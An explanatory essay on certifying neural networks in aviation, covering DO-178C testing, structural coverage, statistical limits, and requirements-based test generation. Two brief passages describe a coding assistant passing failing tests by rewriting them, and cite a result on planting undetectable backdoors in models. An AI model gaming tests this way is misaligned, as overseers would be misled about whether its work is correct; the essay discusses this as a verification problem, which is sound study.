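# Requirements-Based Testing and Structural Analysis of Neural Networks

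## Two ways of verifying software, and what changes when the software is a neural network

Software verification checks that a program does what its requirements call for and, in safety-critical fields such as aviation, that it does nothing else. Engineers do this in two ways. In requirements-based testing, they derive inputs and expected results from a written statement of what the system must do, then run the program without regard to how it was built. In structural analysis, they examine the implementation, which means the lines of code in an ordinary program, or the numbers inside a neural network and the signals that pass through it.

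A neural network is a program that gets most of its behaviour from data. Developers write a general-purpose calculation with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure tunes those numbers on examples until the outputs are good enough. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) gives perception in poor visibility as one job that aviation wants neural networks to do, because conventional engineering cannot readily do it. Aviation has long used structural analysis to check requirements-based tests, but one specific part of this scheme does not work for trained networks.

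The scheme is DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. Two industry bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, published the current version in 2011. The first version dates from 1982 (Holloway and Graydon, *Explicate ’78*, 2018). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts the standard as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets airworthiness rules, and sets out its terms in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The rigour required depends on the damage that faulty software could do. The levels range from A, for software whose failure would be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would have no effect on safety. Engineers also call these design assurance levels, or DALs.

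Under DO-178C, verification has to show that the program satisfies its requirements and give "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality". Darren Cofer, an engineer at Collins Aerospace who served on the committee behind the standard, describes this second part of assurance as showing that there are no surprises, in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020).

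### Tests from the requirements, coverage from the code

A test case consists of inputs, the conditions for running the program, and the expected result. Testers derive every test case from a requirement, at all levels from A to D. *FTP1042 Test Case Definition* (2022), from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, clarifies that the standard does not allow tests written from the code. The requirement therefore serves as the test oracle, the source that determines the correct result. Some test cases use inputs in the normal range, while robustness test cases use abnormal inputs, such as a value beyond the permitted range.

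*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains why a complete set of requirements-based tests can still test a program poorly. The requirements may omit behaviour that the code contains, or they may be less detailed than the code. For example, one programmer told to monitor a stop light writes "red is on if the red lamp is lit", while another writes "red is on if neither green nor yellow is lit". The two versions agree until a bulb fails, and a tester who works from the requirement does not know which one is in the program. Requirements-based tests alone also cannot confirm that the code contains nothing beyond what the requirements specify.

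A tool records which parts of the code execute while the tests run, and the resulting measure is called structural coverage. The committee explained its purpose in the answer to frequently asked question 43 in DO-248C, the standard's companion volume. Coverage analysis provides evidence that engineers have verified the code structure to the degree required for its level, helps demonstrate that unintended functions are absent, and establishes how thorough the requirements-based tests were. Holloway points out in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* that only the last purpose appears explicitly in the standard itself.

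Code written without a requirement may never run during requirements-based tests, and it could do something harmful. If the tests show that every required function works, and coverage shows that those same tests reached all the code, the software is unlikely to do much beyond what the requirements call for. The committee claimed that this combination gives "a greater level of confidence", which is less than proof. It also said that running a piece of code counts only if the tester compares its behaviour with the requirement it came from.

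Chilenski and Kurtz (2007), in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, draw the requirements and the implementation as two overlapping areas. Checking the tests against the requirements will generally reveal a function that the requirements call for and the code lacks, while structural coverage will generally miss it. The reverse is generally true of a function that exists only in the code. This is also why DO-178C gives no credit for tests written by reading the code. The code would then be its own oracle, and no such test could reveal a requirement that nobody implemented.

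When coverage falls short, the engineer has to find out why. The simplest cause is a missing test, which is fixed by testing the part of the requirement that was missed. Sometimes a requirement is missing because nobody wrote down something necessary that the code does. The uncovered code may also be dead, meaning that it was left in by mistake and no input can reach it, so developers remove it. Or it may be deactivated, meaning that developers included it on purpose for another configuration, and they must then show that it cannot switch on by accident. The remaining possibility is that the code can run but no requirement accounts for it.

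A gap in coverage can also result from a simple typing mistake. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a requirement to compute "A and (B xor C)", where "xor" means that exactly one of the two is true. The programmer types B instead of A. Four reviewed test cases all produce the expected output, so testing alone does not reveal the mistake. Coverage analysis then shows that the tests have not properly exercised the "xor" part, and the engineer finds the wrong letter when going back to the requirement to write the missing test.

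How much coverage is enough depends on the level. For example, the decision "if A or B, sound the warning" has two conditions, A and B, each of which can be true or false.

| Measure | What the tests must achieve | Tests that suffice for "A or B" | Required at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Every statement runs at least once | A true, B false | Levels A, B and C |
| Decision coverage | Every decision comes out both true and false | The test above, and both false | Levels A and B |
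| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Each condition changes the outcome by itself | The two tests above, and A false, B true | Level A |

A program that ignored B would also pass the two tests for decision coverage, but it would fail the third test. MC/DC is a compromise, because trying every combination of n conditions takes 2ⁿ tests, while MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a count of the logical expressions in five airborne systems, in which two expressions had 36 or more conditions. At a hundred tests a second, testing every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years. Level D requires no structural coverage.

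### A hidden branch

A small invented routine shows the two kinds of evidence at work. The requirement is to accept a requested altitude in whole feet and return it unchanged if it lies between 0 and 40,000. Anything lower becomes 0, and anything higher becomes 40,000. The programmer delivers this:

```
if h > 40000 then return 40000
if h < 0 then return 0
if h = 31217 then return 0
return h
```

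The third line has no business there. At one altitude out of 40,001, the routine sends the aircraft's target to the ground.

A competent tester works from the requirement and concentrates on the limits. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing values just below, exactly on and just above each comparison point, which gives −1, 0 and 1, and 39,999, 40,000 and 40,001. The tester adds 10,000 and 25,000 as ordinary values, and −5,000 and 99,999 as robustness cases. All ten tests pass. A thousand more tests picked at random from the permitted range would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of including 31,217.

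Even statement coverage, the weakest measure, shows that the "return 0" on the third line never ran during testing. The engineer looks for a requirement that mentions 31,217, finds none, and asks the designers whether one is missing. The engineer also establishes that the line can run, so it is not dead code. The line is then removed. Coverage measurement is not required for Level D software, so there the line could have stayed in.

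The ten tests were still necessary, because a few inputs can achieve coverage without exposing an error. Hayhurst and colleagues note that the inputs 25 and 32,000 achieve MC/DC for the comparison "altitude greater than 2,500", although a program with its threshold at 10,000 would pass both tests. Coverage caught the hidden branch because the extra function had its own line, and it could have missed the same defect if a programmer had written it as arithmetic.

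### The same defect in a neural network

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, in layers. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. A fixed function then turns the sum into the neuron's activation, which is the number it passes on. A common choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. Training sets the weights and biases. In the first aviation uses that AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020) envisages, they then stay fixed in service. (AVSI is the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, a research consortium; manufacturers, NASA and the FAA took part in the project.)

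A network of five neurons can reproduce the altitude limiter, including its defect. Each neuron receives the requested altitude h. The output is the sum of the neurons' activations, each multiplied by its outgoing weight.

| Neuron | Incoming weight | Bias | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −40,000 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −31,216 | −31,217 |
| 4 | 1 | −31,217 | 62,434 |
| 5 | 1 | −31,218 | −31,217 |

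Neurons 1 and 2 do the limiting. The other three contribute nothing below 31,217 feet and cancel out above it. At exactly 31,217 feet, neuron 3 has an activation of 1 and neurons 4 and 5 have activations of 0, so the network subtracts 31,217 from the answer and returns 0. For every whole number of feet, the network gives the same result as the four lines of code.

The program that runs it looks like this:

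```
output = 0
for each neuron:
    sum = weight_in * h + bias
    if sum > 0 then activation = sum else activation = 0
    output = output + weight_out * activation
return output
```

A single test with h at 10,000 runs the loop five times. Neuron 1 has a positive sum and the other four have negative sums, so the program's only "if" evaluates to both true and false. Every statement has also run, so this one test completes statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC. The output, 10,000, is correct. The remaining nine tests pass too, and the coverage report shows no gaps for the engineer to investigate.

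Real networks behave the same way in this respect. Every input goes through the same multiply-and-add loop, and Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that a single test case can yield 100 per cent coverage. Coverage can still be measured as defined, but it no longer shows whether the tests have exercised the software's different behaviours, because the differences between them now lie in the numbers rather than the code.

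*Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) presents applying MC/DC to a neural network as a choice between two bad options. If the activation function is a smooth curve such as the arctangent, a neuron contains no branch and one test satisfies MC/DC. If every ReLU counts as a separate if-then-else statement, the number of possible branch combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and the paper calls MC/DC intractable. That claim is too strong, because MC/DC requires each condition to take effect by itself and does not require every combination. But the network's behaviour depends on which combination of neurons is active. In the five-neuron limiter, only an input of 31,217 activates neurons 1 and 3 and leaves the rest at zero. A collision-avoidance network that AVSI describes as small has 300 such neurons, so it has at most 2³⁰⁰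 combinations. Researchers have since designed coverage measures specifically for networks. The simplest counts the neurons that at least one test has activated, and in the limiter a single input of 50,000 activates all five.

### Weights without requirements, and intent held in data

Because a person chose the weights in the five-neuron table, a suspicious reader would notice 31,217 and ask about it. In a trained network, the training procedure sets the weights by adjusting all of them together, and any one of them may contribute to thousands of different outputs. Cofer (2023) argues in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that layers, neurons, weights and lines of code do not represent design choices traceable to specific requirements, so the standard's traceability objectives become irrelevant. The engineer in the altitude example could ask which requirement explained the third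 line, but the same question about weight number 4,112 makes no sense, because no requirement explains any individual weight, good or bad.

According to AVSI, the safety argument for conventional software combines requirements-driven verification with a clear view of the design's structure. Together, these support the claims that the software implements its functions correctly and that it implements only those functions. A trained network's structure is too obscure to provide that view. Engineers can still test the network against its requirements much as before, but they can no longer examine its structure to find what those tests miss.

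The requirements are also a problem. AVSI, drawing on earlier work on driver assistance, asks what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Nobody can write a complete one, so developers collect labelled pictures instead, and the dataset partly replaces the written requirement. It is a weaker substitute, because it may be incomplete or unrepresentative and guarantees nothing about inputs outside it. In conventional software, structural coverage can reveal a missing requirement. The equivalent fault in a neural network is missing data, which Cofer (2023) lists among the things that coverage cannot detect.

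Cheng and colleagues observed the effect in a network that suggests manoeuvres to a self-driving car on a motorway. Most of the behaviour they wanted was implicit in driving data, but they could state one rule in words, which was that the network should never suggest a large sideways speed to the left when there is a vehicle on the left. They checked that the data contained no violations of this rule, trained networks of several sizes on it, and calculated the largest leftward speed each network could suggest with a vehicle on the left. Across five networks, this maximum ranged from about 0.5 to 2.1 metres per second, so the shared training data had not determined the networks' worst-case behaviour.

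Developers try to contain the problem by stating an operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the altitude limiter, this could be a range of numbers. For a network that reads camera images, it has to cover the weather, the time of day, the kinds of runway and much else, and listing pixel values doesn't help to define these conditions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes the ODD as central to assurance for machine learning, notes that developers get no further guidance on how to define one, and proposes a tabular language for doing so. The lack of guidance matters because testers need the ODD to decide which of a network's inputs are normal and which are off-nominal, a decision that a written range made easy for the limiter.

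### What people mean by "unintended behaviour"

Broadly, unintended behaviour is behaviour that the requirements do not call for. People who work on the problem often use the term more narrowly, and two of them can agree about every output of a network but disagree about whether it has unintended behaviour.

Under DO-178C, an unintended function is one that nobody can trace to a requirement. In conventional software, it corresponds to an identifiable feature, such as particular lines of code, that an engineer can inspect. Cofer writes in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* that in machine learning it may instead emerge from the training data, when an input unlike anything in training triggers a new pattern of activations and an unexpected output.

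Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, in meetings with industry, FAA staff defined intended behaviour as a model's output for inputs inside its ODD, and unintended behaviour as its output for inputs outside it. Oddly, if the altitude limiter returned 0 for an altitude of 31,217 feet, which is well inside the ODD, that would count as intended behaviour with a very large error. The FAA does not ignore such errors, since applicants must address precision, expected error and sensitivity to small changes as separate characteristics. But a manufacturer who shows that a network has no unintended behaviour in this sense has only shown something about the edges of the ODD, and has not ruled out large errors well inside it.

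Cofer (2023) divides the term into three parts, according to where the input lies relative to the training data and the ODD. Generalisation concerns inputs that fall inside the domain but between the training examples. Stability concerns whether small disturbances around a training example can cause large changes in the output. Robustness concerns inputs near the boundary of the domain, which Cofer compares with the robustness test cases of DO-178C. By these definitions, the limiter's defect is a failure of stability if 31,216 was in the training data, because raising that input by one foot changes the output by 31,216 feet. Otherwise it is a failure of generalisation.

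One of Collins's own demonstrations shows that the classification of an error depends on how the ODD is defined. Its engineers used a network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway centreline from camera images. To provoke unsafe behaviour, they trained it only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. No line of code is at fault for the network's errors, which are failures of generalisation if the ODD covers all daylight hours and unintended behaviour in the FAA's sense if it covers only mornings.

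AI alignment studies whether AI systems pursue the aims their developers had in mind. In this field, unintended behaviour means that a system pursues, perhaps very capably, a goal that nobody specified. For example, a coding assistant asked to make failing tests pass might do so by rewriting the tests. It needs no unusual input to do this, and may do it consistently from one run to the next. A tester who checked only whether the tests now pass would record a success.

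## Mathematical limits on what tests and inspection can show

When a system passes every test, the number of tests puts an upper bound on its plausible failure rate in use. The calculation of this bound treats the system as a black box, so it is the same for the altitude limiter's four lines of code, the five-neuron version and a network with a billion weights.

Suppose the system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use, and a tester draws n inputs independently from that same stream. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs enough tests that a system failing at rate p would get through them all no more than 5 per cent of the time:

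(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a rate of one in a thousand, n is 2,995. For small p, n is very close to 3/p, so a target ten times stricter takes about ten times as many tests.

All of this assumes that no test fails. With one failure, the tester needs about 4,740 tests to support the same claim. If the developers fix the fault, they have a new system and the test count starts again from zero. This is a particular problem for neural networks because a fix usually means retraining, which can change every weight.

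The altitude limiter fails at one altitude in 40,001. A tester picking altitudes at random would need about 120,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of finding the failure, while testing every altitude once takes 40,001 tests and is certain to find it. There are too many possible images to test them all in the same way. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) cites 10⁴⁰⁰ as a very conservative lower bound on the number of different images a camera could capture at 1,200 by 1,200 pixels.

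### Targets of one in a billion

Safety-critical industries require very low failure rates. Goldman and Tsotsos report limits for road vehicles and aircraft components. Littlewood and Strigini give examples from nuclear power in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) and in their retrospective on that paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). The last column shows the result of applying the formula to each.

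| System | Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical software, best rate that UK nuclear guidelines let designers assume | 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| Protection system of the Sizewell B reactor | 1 in 10 million demands | 30 million demands |
| Protection system of the proposed UK EPR reactor | 1 in a billion demands | 3 billion demands |
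| Road vehicle | 1 in 100 million driving hours | 300 million hours (34,000 years) |
| Key aircraft component | 1 in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) |

Ten thousand copies running day and night would still need 34 years to reach three billion hours. Large fleets shorten the time needed, which is why the mileage records of driverless cars are useful.

Butler and Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), arrived at an even longer time because they allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a whole ten-hour flight. That implies an average of ten billion hours between failures, or about 1.14 million years for one copy. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. Butler and Finelli then examined the shortcuts that engineers had proposed.

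One shortcut is to extrapolate. Developers test a program until it fails, fix the bug and resume testing, while a "reliability growth model" fits a curve to the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But the last bugs would appear so rarely that, across six programs, finding the final bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

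Redundancy can reduce failures, but by less than a calculation that assumes independent failures would suggest. In a typical scheme, separate teams write three versions of a program, and the versions vote on each output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli added that testing cannot show that failures are independent at the low failure rates that matter. If joint failures happened once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not produce one. Developers who train three networks on the same data and let them vote have at least as much reason to doubt that the networks will fail independently.

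Faster testing has helped more. A controller that processes ten inputs a second and may fail at most once in a billion hours must handle about 10¹⁴ test inputs without failure. A simulator running a million inputs a second would finish in three and a half years, and a thousand such simulators would finish in little more than a day. This estimate is optimistic because inputs a tenth of a second apart in the same flight are nearly identical and hardly count as independent tests. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing also shifts the doubt to whether engineers can trust the test equipment and the oracle.

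In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini also asked whether other evidence could make up the difference. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an engineer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as results come in. An engineer who first considers all failure rates equally likely, and then sees t hours without a failure, should give the system only an even chance of running another t hours without one. The odds improve if the engineer knows that the same development process has produced good software before, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect a dramatic improvement.

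Littlewood and Strigini believed that a team might well build software that fails less than once in a billion hours, but that nobody would know it until the software had been in service for a very long time. Earlier versions of DO-178C set no numerical failure rate for software, on the grounds that no available method could support one, and relied on good development practice. Littlewood and Strigini described this as falling back on "some other, insufficient method of certification". Structural coverage became part of that method, and it is the part that does not work for trained networks.

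In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini denied that the argument defended the standard by showing that it would be unreasonable to demand an impossible demonstration, or that it left failure probabilities no place in discussions of design faults. They also rejected the common claim that they had set a universal limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The strength of the claim that testing can support depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. They also suggested a different kind of claim, that the software probably contains no faults. This claim is reasonable for four lines of code but untenable for an image classifier, since even the best ones have an error rate of about 1 per cent, according to Goldman and Tsotsos, on a standard benchmark that allows five guesses per image.

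### Three assumptions that networks break

The formula applies only if the tester draws tests from the conditions of use. Requirements-based tests are not drawn this way, even for ordinary software, because testers choose values at the limits. The ten tests of the altitude limiter are better at finding bugs than ten random ones, but they cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

For networks that process images, random sampling is itself difficult. Goldman and Tsotsos explain that dataset builders typically choose a list of categories and fill each one from search engines or their own photographs. Statisticians call this quota sampling, and the usual error margins do not apply to it. The effect shows in classifiers trained on two well-known image collections, which did much worse on new test sets that researchers had assembled by the same procedure. Goldman and Tsotsos say larger datasets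 will not help. They allow an exception where someone can record everything the system would see, such as every X-ray taken at one hospital in a year. Even then, the result holds only for that hospital and only if its X-rays stay much the same.

Even a small gap in the sampling limits what any number of tests can show. If a share q of real use consists of conditions missing from the tests, clean results can only bound the failure rate in the remaining 1 − q. If that bound is p, the overall failure rate could still be as high as q + (1 − q)p. For example, if a kind of fog missing from the test set occurs in one hour out of a thousand, the tester cannot claim a failure rate below one in a thousand, even after a trillion clean tests.

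Off-nominal inputs make this worse because nobody knows how often they occur. An engineer can test the network on known sensor faults and invented, strange road scenes, but to turn the results into a failure rate, the engineer must also know how often each will occur in service. For a rare combination of faults, that frequency is a guess, and if the guess is ten times too low, so is the combination's estimated contribution to the failure rate.

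The formula also assumes that the tester recognises a failure, which is difficult without a complete specification. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that people can still specify partial properties, for example that a slight change to a photograph should not change the answer. If a network passes three thousand tests of such a property, the tester can estimate an upper limit on how often it violates that property, but not on how often it fails in other ways. For the coding assistant that rewrites its tests, a longer trial would add more passes to the record without showing that its code works.

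### A statistical certificate for neural networks

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators certify AI systems by sampling. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and a range of disturbances that the system must withstand. The developer then measures the failure rate with two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which need no access to the network's weights. Requiring the authority to commit to a number in advance improves on current AI law, which, as Levy and Perl note, does not specify one.

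RoMA makes many slightly altered copies of a single input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian. For each copy, it records the network's confidence in its strongest wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, the tool can calculate the chance of a score high enough to cause an error, without running billions of tests to observe one.

The estimate therefore depends on the shape of the curve far from the data. A probability of one in a billion corresponds to a score six standard deviations above the average, and a sample of 5,000 rarely contains a value beyond four. RoMA checks that the scores look normal, but only in the range where it has scores. Levy and Perl report that the tool's estimates come close to exact results. In one comparison on language models, it estimated 94.44 per cent robustness where the true figure was 94.61 per cent. That accuracy is good for many purposes,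 but the error is still more than a million times larger than one in a billion. Butler and Finelli had warned against using a model that works at moderate failure rates to support claims about tiny ones. The altitude limiter shows how such an extrapolation could fail, since its output follows the input foot by foot and then drops to zero at a single value.

The second tool, gRoMA, averages results over many inputs from one category and uses a general theorem, Hoeffding's inequality, to bound the error of the average. Levy and Perl say developers can use the theorem to calculate in advance how many samples they need for a target of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence. They do not give the number, which is ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a million images a second, that would take about 73,000 years. Failure-free testing would need 4.6 billion images for the same claim,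 because the bound from Hoeffding's inequality does not tighten when the failure rate is close to zero.

The proposal also relies on the other assumptions. It excludes deliberate attacks and inputs outside the agreed range. Its worked example, an emergency braking system, weights glare, lens scratches and sensor noise by how often each occurs, which requires knowing those frequencies. The example starts with images that the network already classifies correctly, so it leaves out pedestrians the network misses on a clear day. It also contains no measurements. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, leading to the certification of an unsafe system. The method could be useful for a network with a well-defined job and a modest target, but it does not make a target of one in a billion achievable.

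### Counting activation patterns

Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that evaluators should look at how a network reaches its decisions instead of measuring its accuracy. This requires structural analysis, which is also limited by large numbers, though of a different kind.

*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) uses the term "activation pattern" for the set of ReLU neurons that an input activates. All inputs with the same pattern form a region, and within each region the network computes a single linear function. Activation patterns are thus a network's closest equivalent to the paths through an ordinary program. A network with N neurons can have at most 2ᴺ patterns. For 300 neurons, that limit is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than any test campaign could cover.

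But most of these patterns never occur. The five-neuron limiter has 32 conceivable patterns, but its neurons switch on one after another as the altitude rises, so only six patterns can occur. The collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons have five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. A formula that Serra and colleagues quote from earlier work lowers the maximum number of patterns for these networks to about 1.8 × 10³⁸.

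The typical number is lower still. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, found that a network with randomly set weights has on average roughly n^d/d! patterns, where n is the number of neurons and d the number of inputs. For 300 neurons and five inputs, that is about 20 billion, which a computer can handle. In their experiments the count changed little during training, even when they made the networks memorise random data.

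So covering the patterns that actually occur is not necessarily impossible for small networks with few inputs, but it remains impossible for networks that process camera images. A colour image of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels contains 4.3 million numbers, and when a network has no more neurons than inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's limit is 2ᴺ again. An average over random weights is also of little use for assessing a network that somebody has deliberately altered.

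Even complete coverage could miss errors, because one test per region checks only one point in it. Suppose the limiter also accepted fractions of a foot. An input of 31,216.001 would fall in the first faulty region and produce an output of about 31,185. A tolerant tester might accept that error of 31 feet, but at the far end of the same region the output is zero.

### What NP-completeness means in practice

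An analyst can also use mathematics to determine, without sampling, whether any input in a given range produces a forbidden output. Developers of the collision-avoidance system had earlier tested it in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If every encounter had passed, and the simulations had matched real traffic perfectly, the formula would support a failure rate below about one in 500,000 encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wanted an answer that covered every possible input to the networks meant to replace that system.

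They also argued that the question is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and it is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. No known method solves all cases of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only moderately with the size of the case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

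In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found flaws in the proof and repaired them. Katz and colleagues had reasoned that one can guess a bad input and run the network to check it, but they had not shown that the input could be written down briefly enough. Sälzer and Lange guess the activation pattern instead. Once the pattern is fixed, every neuron follows a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly determine whether any input with that pattern is bad. The difficulty is in choosing among the patterns, and the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

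The result means that no known tool is guaranteed to give a quick answer for every network and every property, though a particular network may still be easy to analyse. Katz and colleagues found that fixing about a tenth of the neurons as on or off often determined the rest. Their tool proved several properties of the 300-neuron networks but ran out of time on others. The theoretical limit is stricter for ordinary programs with unrestricted loops, because no algorithm can decide such questions in general, yet engineers still verify useful programs.

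The need to choose what to prove is a harder limit to overcome. An analyst could correctly prove that the altitude limiter never returns a value below 0 or above 40,000 and still miss the defect. To find it, the analyst has to check whether the output always equals the input within the permitted range. That check is obvious for the altitude limiter because the requirement specifies it, but there is no equivalent check when the requirement is a collection of labelled pictures.

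Hard cases may be rare in ordinary training, but someone who wants to hide a behaviour can create one on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant behaviour that no practical amount of testing will reveal. Under the same assumptions, for some types of model, planted behaviour can be hidden even from someone who inspects all the weights and training data.

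## Experiments that test networks against written requirements, including off-nominal inputs

Most faults in neural networks are accidental, and tests written from requirements find many of them. For a network that takes camera images, the hard part is producing images that match a written requirement. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for doing this and tries it on 23 requirements.

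### From a sentence to a test

One of the requirements is for a network that steers and accelerates a simulated car. If another vehicle is in front, in the same lane and within 10 metres, the network must not accelerate. The "if" part is the precondition, which defines the inputs the requirement covers, and the rest is the postcondition, which defines the outputs it permits.

The team derived this rule from a Virginia law against following too closely, but deliberately made it weaker. Its ten-metre distance is shorter than any the state's driving manual would allow, and the rule forbids speeding up but does not require braking. Any failure of the test is therefore a violation of the law, but the test may miss some violations.

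The postcondition is easy to check because it only requires that the network's acceleration output not be above zero. The precondition is much harder because each image consists of 691,200 numbers, and nobody can write a formula over them for "in the same lane" that still works with worn paint, bends and shadows. Mozumder and colleagues avoid this problem by using a glossary of features that an image either has or lacks. For example, "within 10 metres" means that one of three distance bands applies: under 4 metres, 4 to 7, or 7 to 10.

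The method then goes as follows:

1. Label the training images with glossary terms. For driving scenes, a program reads a scene graph, which records the objects in a picture and where they are relative to the car. For faces and animals, a vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question about each term.
2. Pick out the images that satisfy the precondition.
3. Fine-tune an image generator called Flux on those images, with the precondition as their caption. This took about 80 minutes for each driving requirement.
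4. Prompt the generator with the precondition to produce new images.
5. Run the network on each new image and check the postcondition.

Without fine-tuning, Flux produced driving scenes with cars facing the wrong way and a camera that changed height. The team also tried two existing test generators, one of which blurs, rotates and brightens images, but neither produced many images that met the preconditions. According to *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026), altering raw pixels also usually leaves an image's content unchanged, so the tester learns little about how a network responds to meaningful changes.

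| Images | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 6 | A very thick 7 must get the label 7 |
| CelebA-HQ, faces | 6 | If a person wears glasses and a hat, the network must detect the glasses |
| SGSM, simulated driving | 7 | If the light is red or yellow, the car must slow down |
| ImageNet, photographs | 4 | An animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs must get the label of some kind of bird |

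### What the tests found

The team trained classifiers to recognise the glossary terms. These judged that 91.9 per cent of the generated images for digits, faces and driving met their preconditions. The average for driving alone was 82.3 per cent, and the figure for one driving requirement was 65 per cent.

The classifiers make mistakes too. They detected both glasses and wavy hair in only 54.6 per cent of real photographs labelled as showing both. The team inspected ten of the rejected photographs and found that one showed no glasses and four showed no wavy hair, so half of the ten were mislabelled. A tester who generates inputs needs an oracle for the inputs as well as for the outputs. An invalid image that passes also adds to the score without testing anything.

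The team generated 1,000 images for each requirement and repeated this ten times. The networks failed at least one test on 17 of the 19 requirements. Where more than a tenth of the tests failed, several team members inspected 30 of the failures to see whether the images were valid. Most were valid, with one exception.

The exception was a requirement to accelerate when the light is green and no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. About 11 per cent of the tests failed, but all 30 inspected images had a vehicle within 10 metres. In these cases the network did not accelerate towards a nearby car, which is what the requirement about close following demands. After the team removed images with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead from the generator's training data, only one test in 1,000 failed, again on an invalid image. Mozumder and colleagues report false positive rates below 11.5 per cent, but these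 are shares of all tests, including those that passed. Among the inspected failures for the green-light requirement, the rate was 100 per cent.

The network very often failed the requirement to slow down for a red light, even though the images were valid. The team inspected the images and found that the red light was far down the road. A developer would probably add a distance to the requirement rather than change the network. In conventional software, structural coverage can also lead an engineer to revisit the requirements, but here someone had to inspect the images to find the problem.

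The four ImageNet requirements gave a similar result. Three networks with accuracies of 85 to 87 per cent passed between 93.7 and 99.5 per cent of the tests, which were easier than ordinary classification because any kind of bird counted as correct. All three networks shared 36.3 per cent of the 932 failures the team examined. The most common wrong answers in this group were two large flowers, the cardoon and the daisy, and one of the pictures showed a moth on a daisy. The requirement specified a single real animal but did not rule out a prominent flower.

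### Off-nominal inputs and the missing oracle

The altitude limiter's requirement covers values outside the permitted range, so every numeric input has an expected output. Image requirements rarely specify an output for every possible input. For an off-nominal input, the source of the expected output depends on where the input lies relative to the ODD.

| Position of the input | Example | Source of the expected output | Main difficulty |
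|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, but inside the ODD | A dust storm on Mars | The ordinary requirement, which still applies | Someone has to think of the case |
| At the edge of the ODD | The thickest digit that the system must read | The requirement on that side of the edge | People may not be able to tell which side it is on |
| Outside the ODD | A snow scene, for a network meant for dry roads | A separate requirement to reject the input | The system may also reject good inputs |

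The face requirements in *RBT4DNN* test rare inputs inside the domain. The team chose pairs of features at random from those that occur together in less than about 1 per cent of the photographs. The pass rates for glasses with a hat and glasses with brown hair were both below 90 per cent. The pictures that failed for two other pairs suggested that the person's gender might affect whether the network detected the glasses, although no requirement mentioned gender.

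*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) systematically tests whether features that a requirement does not mention influence a network's output. It starts with 100 images on which the network meets the requirement and uses an image-editing model to change one such feature. Ten edits of each image give 1,000 tests per feature. Each edited image keeps the expected output of the original, because the edit should make no difference.

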